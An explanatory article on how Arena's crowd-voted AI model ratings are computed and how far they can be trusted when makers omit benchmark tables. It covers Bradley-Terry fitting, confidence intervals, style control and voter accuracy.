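# Can an AI model's Elo score or leaderboard rank be trusted when its maker leaves out benchmark results?

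## Ratings, benchmark tables and composite indexes

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new large language models many times a year, usually with figures meant to show how good each model is. These may include an Arena rating, which comes from members of the public voting between two anonymous answers; a benchmark table, which lists scores on separate tests; or a composite index, which merges the results of many tests into one number. Many releases include more than one of these, but some companies lead with the rating and publish few or no test results. Readers then have to decide how much to trust the rating without those results.

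### The Arena rating

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare two language models in a "battle". According to Arena's *How It Works*, the user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site sets no questions of its own, so users decide the subjects. *Chatbot Arena*, the research paper on the site (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), described two further buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for people who cannot choose. Undecided users could also keep chatting with both models before voting, but few can have done so at length, because the average conversation in the paper's data had 1.3 turns.

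The names stay hidden because a user who knew that one model came from a famous company might vote for the company. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the user casts it before the names appear. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles without users asking for them, and it has counted those votes too since May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

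Arena computes a rating for each model from all its battles. People commonly call this rating an Elo score, after the rating system in chess, but Arena calculates it with the closely related Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each competitor a strength number and derives the probability that one beats another from the difference between their numbers. A rating is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same board. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text board (2026) with 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 7 points means that voters would prefer the leader in about 51 of every 100 decided battles between the two. The ratings reflect voters' preferences rather than a count of correct answers, and voters don't have to check an answer before voting on it.

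Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in spring 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the launch post, says they used votes because people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. They also wanted a system that could place a new model after fairly few comparisons and put all the models in a single order. Their first table ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot from their own group, came first with an Elo rating of 1,169. By November 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, and Vicuna-13B ranked 393rd.

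Arena has changed hands and names, so older sources call it Chatbot Arena or LMArena. The research group of students and faculty behind it gave it its own site in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). It dropped the "LM" in January 2026, by which time it reported more than 5 million monthly users. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported annualised revenue of $100 million from that service. When LMArena announced the company, it called neutrality "essential to the success of our business".

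Arena now runs many boards, so "first on Arena" means little without the name of the board. Text, web development (where models build the visible front end of a site, among other things), search, documents, images and video each have a separate board with its own ratings. Arena also opened a board in June 2026 for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It ranks agents by what happens in users' working sessions, with no pairwise votes. The signals now include task completion, praise against complaint, response to correction and reliability at the command line. A figure from the agent board is therefore not an Arena rating in the sense above.

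Readers can also filter the text board by subject, which changes the order of the models. On the same November day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth overall but outside the top fifteen on Arena's ranking for software prompts (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranked outside the top fifteen overall but eleventh for software. The gaps in points are small, and some of these differences in rank may be due to chance. The software rating still records which answers people preferred, but only for prompts about software.

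### Benchmark tables

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands at a computer's terminal, and automatic checks pass or fail the result. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, and another language model checks whether each reply matches the stored answer. Universities, testing firms and AI companies all write such tests. The result is usually a percentage that shows roughly how often the model succeeded at the tasks under the conditions of that run.

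A benchmark table is a list of such scores, usually published with a model release, either in the announcement or in a technical document called a model card. The model's maker normally compiles the table and chooses which results to include, so it is no more neutral in origin than a press release, although each row is at least a claim about a specific test.

A table can show where a model is strong and where it is weak, which a single number cannot. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives an example from one composite index, where Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0. That total combines scores of 40.6 for knowledge work (roughly, office tasks), 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Another model could score 26 in all four and get the same total, but the two would suit different buyers. Preference win rates can also vary by topic. Chiang and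 colleagues took samples of 30 prompts on several topics and had a language model judge GPT-4 against the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won about 97% of the time on programming a game in Python and 53% on recommending films, so an overall win rate for that pair depends heavily on how many people ask about films.

A good table also gives test conditions that others can reproduce. For example, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their makers, states in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* how many times it runs each task (three, for Terminal-Bench 4.0), how much text a model may produce, which tools the model may use, how much randomness the settings allow, and how many times the firm retries after a failed connection (up to 30). An outsider with the tasks and access to the model can rerun the test and check the score.

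Nobody can fully rerun an Arena battle, because even if the same two models get the same prompt again, the original vote came from one person on one day. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, since Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the data, according to its paper *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). This guards against miscalculation, but it doesn't show whether the voters were right.

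Benchmark tables have weaknesses too. Chiang and colleagues granted that fixed tests are cheap and reproducible, but listed three problems with them. Questions with set answers don't capture the open-ended conversations of real use. Test questions leak into training data over time, so a model may have seen them already (this is called contamination). And for many complex tasks, nobody can write down a definitive right answer. Keeping test questions private guards against leaks, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the test exactly. Artificial Analysis does this with one of its tests, a set of 657 office-software workflows.

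### Composite indexes

A composite index merges the results of many benchmarks into one number. A third party, rather than the model's maker, usually publishes it. The two that matter most here are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

The Artificial Analysis index (version 5.0.1) is a weighted average of nine tests that the firm runs itself, with each of the four categories in the Mistral example getting a quarter of the weight. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by its own count, into a single estimate of each model's general capability. Some of the scores come from its own runs, some from independent leaderboards and some from developers' reports. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and it warns that a value means nothing by itself. The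 same is true of an Arena rating, though that is based on votes instead of task scores.

Votes and tests overlap somewhat. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style scores out of its index because the index needs results between 0 and 1, but Artificial Analysis gives 15% of its index's weight to a test of long office projects that produces an Elo score. The judges in that test are language models, however, and the score comes partly from head-to-head comparisons and partly from fixed pass-or-fail criteria.

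An index also depends on somebody running the tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it lists a model. If a maker publishes only a rating, others can still test the model once they have access to it, but the index may have no figure for it in the first days after release.

### Why one number attracts readers

Readers of a fifteen-row benchmark table have to decide which rows matter and how to compare two models that each win some of them. A single score lets them rank models without making those decisions. It also fits in a headline, and lets somebody who knows nothing about the tests say which model is "best". The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025) observed that billions of dollars of investment were by then being judged partly on Arena scores.

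There is also some statistical support for using a single number for general ability. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 across categories. So a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. But a correlation of 0.73 leaves plenty of exceptions, and an exception may be what matters most to someone choosing a model for one job. These correlations are also only between benchmarks, so they don't show that Arena votes follow the same order.

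### What it means to trust a rating without a table

"Leaves out benchmark results" covers three situations that call for different answers.

In one case, the maker leads with the rating but also publishes a full benchmark table. "Full" has no sharp definition because there is no list of required benchmarks, but a table can reasonably be called full if it covers the main kinds of work the maker offers the model for, including the tests that rivals report. Leading with the rating is then a matter of emphasis, and a reader who distrusts it can check the table.

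In another case, the maker gives the rating and a few favourable test results. This may be more informative than a bare rating, but the reader does not know how many other tests the maker ran. If the maker ran twenty and published only the best four results, that is selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish after seeing them. The four scores can all be accurate and still mislead readers about the model's overall performance.

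Then there is the rating alone. The reader has one figure, from voters, and no result on any task with a checkable answer.

Trusting a rating can mean three things. A reader may take it as an accurate measure of which answers Arena's voters prefer, as a measure of a model's ability to get things right, or as grounds for saying that one model is ahead of another.

Each Arena rating has a confidence interval, a range that reflects chance variation in the votes, so Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank sorts models by score and never allows a tie. In November 2026, it placed Claude Fable 5.2 eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 ninth, though both had a displayed rating of 1,502. The rank spread gives the best and worst places consistent with the confidence intervals, and Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. A press release that gives only the raw rank omits the uncertainty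 in the model's position.

A rating can deserve one of these kinds of trust without deserving the others. It could record preferences accurately even if voters reward pleasant answers over correct ones. It could also track ability well enough to separate models 200 points apart but not models 7 points apart. A missing benchmark table doesn't make the rating a less accurate record of preferences, because the votes are the same whether or not the maker publishes its test scores. But it does remove the most obvious way to check the rating as a measure of ability.

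## How votes become a rating

Arena turns votes into model ratings using a formula that links ratings to the chance of winning and a procedure for finding the ratings that best fit the votes. It has kept the same formula since 2023 but replaced the procedure.

### The Elo update

The formula comes from chess. If model A's rating is d points higher than model B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

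When the ratings are equal, d is 0 and the probability is one half. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or a probability of about 91%. The 400 and the 10 are conventions, and other values would only stretch or shrink the scale.

An Elo system updates the ratings after every game. It takes the actual result S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, one half for a draw), subtracts the expected result E from the formula above, and moves the rating by a multiple of the difference:

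R' = R + K(S − E)

Here R is the old rating, R' is the new one, and K limits how much a single battle can change it. In a copy of Arena's early code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, K is 4 and every model starts at 1,000. When two new models meet in their first battle, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner moves to 1,002 and the loser to 998. Unexpected wins earn more points: beating a model rated 100 points higher earns 2.6, while beating one rated 100 points lower earns 1.4.

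The final ratings depend on the order of the games, because later games have more influence. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and each win 50 games against the other. With K = 4, A finishes about 65 points below B if it wins the first 50 and loses the rest, and about 65 points above B if it loses the first 50 and wins the rest.

This is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, but a released language model mostly stays the same. In a December 2023 post on *Chatbot Arena*, Arena's team gave this as one reason for dropping the Elo update. The other was that they had the full history of every battle, so they didn't need a method that works one game at a time. They had earlier tried to find a K that kept ratings stable and still let strong new models rise quickly, then settled on computing Elo scores for 1,000 random orderings of the votes. This gave stable ratings, but the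 confidence intervals were too wide.

The assumption that models stay the same doesn't always hold, because a company can change a model behind its public interface without notice. Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them for the new method, the March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Voters may really have preferred the older version, but the post also suggested that Arena's users had changed, or that the comparison was unfair because the older version hadn't faced newer rivals.

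### The Bradley-Terry fit

The replacement was a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the battles at once. Each model has a strength, written ξ, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξA − ξB)))

This is the Elo curve in different units. The fit looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. For each battle, let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and let p be the probability of A winning under a given set of strengths. The fit then maximises

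log-likelihood = Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where the sum runs over every battle. Shuffling the battles leaves the sum unchanged, so their order no longer matters. At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won, which makes small examples easy to check by hand.

This calculation is a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Arena describes each battle as a row of numbers with one column per model. The two competing models get −1 and +1, and every other model gets 0. The regression's coefficient for each model is that model's strength.

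This form lets Arena add columns for other things that affect votes. Style control, for example, adds columns for length and formatting. In May 2026 Arena added two more columns for the battles it creates out of ordinary chats. Voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also produced the earlier replies in the conversation. The regression estimates both effects and separates them from the models' strengths.

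Arena then converts the strengths to the familiar chess range:

rating = 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) × ξ

Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* derives the factor 400/ln 10, about 173.7, by writing the Elo formula with e instead of 10. Arena says only that it multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which is correct if they are already in base-10 logarithms. Neither the multiplication nor the addition changes any prediction.

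LMArena released its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, under a licence that allows free reuse. The company said the package powered every leaderboard on its site and ran more than 30 times faster than the previous code.

### Three models on one scale

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats model C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. A 60% win rate implies a gap of about 70.4 points, and a 70% win rate implies about 147. The gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to about 141, not 147, so no set of ratings can match all three results exactly. The best fit puts about 72 points between A and B and the same between B and C. If B is set at 1,000, A gets 1,072 and C gets 928.

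| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate from the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 60.3% |
| B against C | 60% | 60.3% |
| A against C | 70% | 69.7% |

The ratings are a compromise, but they fit the results very well. A's expected wins are 60.3 + 69.7 = 130, the same number it won.

If C instead beats A by 60 to 40, each model beats the next in a circle, and each has 100 wins and 100 losses. The fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. Three evenly matched models would also get equal ratings.

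The fit fails here because it assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. Under that assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the assumptions behind rating models of this kind. Readers need the win rates for each pair to check it. The launch post for *Chatbot Arena* compared those rates with the ones its Elo ratings predicted and found that they matched relatively well, though for only nine models.

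### What a gap in points means

The Elo formula turns any gap into an expected win rate, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 8 | 51% |
| 31 | 54% |
| 48 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Near the top of a crowded leaderboard, voters may only slightly prefer a model to one ranked much lower. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the one in 20th place, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points.

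Only the differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Whoever fits the ratings therefore has to choose a reference point. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang and colleagues, fixed one model's strength at zero, while Ameli and colleagues set the average strength to zero.

Comparing ratings across dates can therefore mislead. Vicuna-13B led the first table in May 2023 with 1,169, and GPT-4-Turbo led in December 2023 with 1,217. The 48-point gap implies a 57% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo, which would make the two look fairly close. But the nine models in the first table averaged 999, so Vicuna-13B was about 170 points above the average of a weak field. In December's much stronger field, even the larger Vicuna-33B was 124 points behind GPT-4-Turbo.

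Scores on Arena's separate boards aren't directly comparable, because each board has its own prompts, voters and zero point. The boards can also use different fits. In August 2025, Arena switched its search board to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, without style control, because style seemed to affect search votes differently. A model that has 1,500 on one board and 1,400 on another isn't necessarily better at the first kind of work. Its lead over a particular rival on each board is more informative.

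### Ties and uneven pairings

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so since changing its method in 2023, Arena has counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The early code treated "both are bad" votes the same way, so a tie between two excellent answers had the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two useless ones.

Counting ties as half wins pulls ratings together. Suppose model A wins 40 battles against model B, loses 20 and ties 40. With ties as half wins, A scores 60 out of 100 and leads by 70 points. Without the ties, A has won 40 of 60 and leads by 120. Both figures are valid, but the first covers all battles and the second only the decided ones. A reader who uses the 70-point gap to estimate A's share of decided votes will slightly underestimate it.

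Other models treat ties differently. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that judges can't tell two competitors apart when their difference in strength falls below some threshold. Davidson's 1970 model gives ties their own probability. Both make ties more likely as two competitors get closer in strength. When Ameli and colleagues applied these models to Arena's votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tie threshold vary from pair to pair cut those errors about a hundredfold. So it is too simple to assume that Arena's voters are equally prone to declare a tie for every pair. Arena-Rank's first release still had only the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for extra columns.

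Some pairs of models also meet far more often than others. New models start with few votes, and retired models stop collecting them. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues were choosing pairs deliberately, favouring those where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. This uneven pairing would affect only the precision of the ratings if votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but it can change the order of the models when they don't.

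Suppose A and B in the same circle fight 1,000 battles, with A still winning 60%, while the other two pairs stay at 100 battles each. An unweighted fit now puts A about 30 points above C and C about 30 points above B. A leads B by about 60 points only because the site paired them ten times as often as the other pairs.

Weighting corrects this. Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so every pair counted equally. In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved version, which also weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. In the circle example, weighting the three pairs equally makes the ratings equal again.

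Arena describes its current policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It typically samples public models uniformly, with some adjustments, and says the reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Unbiased scores are right on average, but any one score can still be off. When two models are rarely paired, their few votes get a large weight, which magnifies the random error in those votes. Arena reported wider confidence intervals after adopting the reweighting.

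### Confidence intervals and ranks

The ± figure beside each score is its confidence interval, according to Arena's help pages (2026). Suppose a new model faces opponents of about its own strength, every battle has a winner, and Arena already knows the opponents' ratings exactly. After n votes, the 95% interval is then roughly ±680/√n points, so halving it takes four times as many votes. That is ±22 after 1,000 votes, the minimum before Arena lists a model, and ±7 after 10,000.

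Arena used to estimate its confidence intervals by bootstrapping: it drew many random samples from the votes and refitted the ratings to each one. In July 2025 it switched to a direct formula, after finding that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. The 2024 paper had already proposed intervals of this sort, using "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula isn't exactly right.

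Valid here means that the interval covers the rating the same procedure would produce with unlimited votes. The interval doesn't account for errors in the formula itself or for an unusual mix of voters or prompts. With a million votes, the three models in the circle would have equal ratings and tiny intervals, but every predicted win rate would still be wrong by ten percentage points.

The example output on the public page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package shows how intervals become ranks. It lists the top ten models from a release of votes from July 2025. Five of them appear below, with rank spreads calculated by applying Arena's rule to only those ten models.

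| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| Grok 3, preview | 1,071 | 1,064 to 1,079 | 8 | 3 to 10 |

The best rank in a model's rank spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a single rank after allowing for chance in the votes. OpenAI's o3 is fourth by score, but the intervals are consistent with any rank from second to ninth.

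Arena's earlier rule, from the 2024 paper, gave each model only the best rank in this range. Under that rule, the March preview, Grok 4 and o3 would all have ranked second. The rule was unlikely to rank a model too low, but it did nothing to prevent ranking one too high. "Joint first" in an old press release may therefore mean only that no other model was clearly ahead.

For comparing two particular models, the gap between their scores and their two intervals are a better guide than the ranks. The current spreads are cautious and can treat two models as tied even when their intervals don't touch, as with the March preview of Gemini and the preview of Grok 3. Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie either. The March preview leads o3 by 18 points, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9. The lead is therefore slightly more than two standard errors,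 which is usually enough to count as statistically significant.

### Why the other models and the prompts matter

When every pair of models has equal weight, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks models in the same order as their average win rate against all the others. The fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, and a higher rating raises expected wins against every opponent, so the model with more wins must have the higher rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result and connects it to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others the voters place below it. The proof assumes that all pairs are equally likely, a condition Arena tries to recreate through weighting. The live board's fit also includes columns for style and position, so its order matches average win rate only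 approximately.

In a Borda count, the order of two candidates can depend on a third, which is a well-known weakness. Suppose voters prefer A to B by 55 to 45. If only those two are on the leaderboard, A leads by 35 rating points. Then C joins and loses to A by 60 to 40 and to B by 75 to 25. A now has 115 wins in 200 battles and B has 120, so B leads by 12 points, even though voters still prefer A to B by 55 to 45.

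How much this matters depends on how well a single scale describes the votes. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, a new competitor would affect the others' ratings only by chance. Hays and colleagues proved that, in this case, the effect on any model's chance of coming first shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. In the example with C, the formula doesn't hold, and more votes would only confirm B's lead. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that people could exploit this dependence on supposedly irrelevant models to raise a chosen model's rank.

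A rating also averages over prompts. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts but only 40% of other prompts. If half the prompts are about coding, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If the share of coding prompts falls to 30%, A wins 49% and trails by 7 points. Neither model has changed, so a change in a rating between two dates may reflect a change in what people ask.

Finally, a vote counts the same whether the voter cares a little or a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather see other content than information about grants for low-income students, so training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The few who needed the information lose far more than each of the others gains. Similarly, a model whose answers are slightly more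 pleasant than a rival's on 60 prompts and badly wrong on 40 can win on Arena by 60 votes to 40, which puts it 70 points ahead.

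## What voters reward

The imaginary model that beat its rival by 60 votes to 40 lost those 40 because voters noticed that its answers were badly wrong, but real voters may not notice such errors. They can see immediately whether an answer is clear, friendly and well laid out, but checking its facts, its proof or its code takes longer and sometimes requires expertise they don't have. Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that manual fact-checking is slow and that votes may therefore not always reflect accuracy.

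Surge AI, which sells human-graded data to AI developers, describes two battles from Arena. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer pointed out the difference. In the other, a user wanted to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer laid out a plan with sample portfolios, and the losing answer explained that this was mathematically impossible. Surge AI runs a rival leaderboard called Antidote and picked these cases to make its argument. They show that voters can miss plain errors, but they don't show how often this happens.

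### How style control works

In August 2024, users wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, tested whether presentation partly explained these rankings.

The method starts by measuring four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature it then takes the relative difference between the two answers:

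z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference scores 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalised the four differences so that it could compare their effects.

These differences become four extra columns in the regression that produces the ratings:

log-odds that A wins = (ξA − ξB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

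Each γ is the effect of one style feature on the vote. The fit estimates the model strengths and the style effects together. It can tell them apart because a model's answers are longer than its rival's in some battles and shorter in others. LMSYS fitted three versions and got these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
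| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the rest. If the normalised scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of 43 rating points. One standard deviation more of lists is worth about 5. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more of them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes the same overlap in its study of Compar:IA, a voting site backed by the French government.

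Style control removes the part of a model's lead that the style columns explain, rather than deducting a fixed penalty for each bullet point. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, and its answer is always one unit longer. The win rate alone implies a lead of 70 points. If the extra length is worth 43 points, as estimated from the other battles on the site, A keeps a lead of 27 points. That corresponds to winning about 54% of battles in which the two answers are equally long.

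The adjustment moved several well-known models in 2024. Ranks could be shared under the rule of the time.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard-prompt rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

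LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own table ranks the model sixth overall both before and after. The two small models' drops are much clearer. Much of their high ranking came from how they presented their answers.

Style control now appears to be the default on Arena's text board, because the changelog treats the search board's ratings without it as an exception. A text rating in a press release therefore probably already excludes the measured effects of length and formatting. Arena also corrects for the two biases it found in battles made from ordinary chats, and it filters votes before calculating ratings. In July 2025, for instance, its limit on repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes.

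### What the adjustment leaves in

Style control can only remove the effect of features that someone has measured. It includes no measure of flattery or confident tone, so a model keeps any points it gains by praising the user's question or sounding confident.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* (2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost to very negative answers 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to requests such as "roast me". After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said it would soon offer the adjustment in every category, but its changelog from July 2025 to October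 2026 doesn't mention tone or emojis.

Adjusting for style can also overcorrect, because style and quality often go together. A model that works through a maths problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. If voters reward it for being right, the regression may attribute the win to length and lower the model's score. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Unlike ordinary votes, a trial could separate the effects of length and quality by showing different voters the same content at different lengths.

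Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) has the same difficulty. Scale AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers and runs Showdown, a voting board that competes with Arena. There, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of that gap may be due to quality, since better models may also write more. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

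Its adjustment still changed the top of the table. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, mostly because of the length of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, had tended to rank lower partly because they often answered in plain text without headings or bold type. A developer could fix that with one line of instructions, so the missing formatting is very weak evidence of what the models can do.

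### How good the votes are

The most reassuring audit comes from *BigCodeArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for programming that runs the code each model writes, so that users see the result before they vote. Two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 of the site's sessions without seeing the original votes. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the users.

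That result may not carry over to a text battle about history or medicine, where the voter has nothing to run and can judge only the text. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Surge AI judged Arena's voters much more harshly. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a result it published under the heading "52% Wrong". If each vote had been a straight choice between two answers, a coin toss would have agreed with Surge slightly more often than the voters did. But Surge doesn't explain how it picked the votes or who re-judged them, and a preference it disagrees with isn't necessarily a factual error. The figure is too poorly documented to compare with the *BigCodeArena* result, and it comes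 from a company that benefits if people stop trusting Arena.

Surge AI's claim that Arena has no quality control is now wrong, even if it was true when written. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. This filter can catch someone who clicks at random, but not an honest voter who believes a false claim.

Arena's fact-checking project is the largest study of the problem. By July 2026, Arena had extracted more than 2 million claims from real conversations, including about 130,000 text battles, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles. Answers averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors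 probably cluster in some answers, so the real share is likely lower, but voters must still see false claims often.

Arena then scored models on accuracy, giving each battle to the answer whose claims were more likely to be true on average. Across models, this score had only a weak positive correlation with the preference score. Arena didn't report how often voters chose the less accurate answer, which would be the most direct measure of how well they spot errors. Still, the weak correlation is a strong reason for caution about treating an Arena rating as a measure of truthfulness.

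Readers can now switch on a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, though the default board leaves it out. As the weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most of the top models lost points, as expected, because when two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one usually score closer to average on the other. The accuracy score also ranks a short answer with one true claim above a long one with nineteen true claims and one false.

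Who votes may matter as well as how carefully they vote. Among Scale AI's users, 89% have a college degree, the median age is 31, and about a third live in Asia. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, matched users' prompts with the jobs on their résumés and found that people in different professions use language models for different things. Two sites with different users would therefore collect votes on different questions even if everyone had the same taste. Arena sorts prompts into its professional categories by subject, so the categories can't show whether doctors and students would choose different answers to the same question.

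Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that they have risen as people have got used to better models. A rating mostly doesn't show this, because if everybody becomes harder to please, "both are bad" votes become more common but don't favour either model.

### What people ask

The most detailed public breakdown of Arena's prompts is from 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sorted prompts from late May to late July of that year into categories that overlap:

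| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37% |
| Coding | 26% |
| Instruction following | 21% |
| Creative writing | 12% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

The prompts came in more than 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. Coding made up only 12% of prompts on Scale AI's board, so a model that is unusually good at programming would have more chance to show it on Arena.

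These shares are approximate because a language model assigns the categories. In LMArena's test, the classifier identified only about 60% of the prompts that a panel of larger models had labelled hard. The mix has probably also changed since then, because the battles that Arena now makes from ordinary chats tend to have longer questions, harder prompts and more coding.

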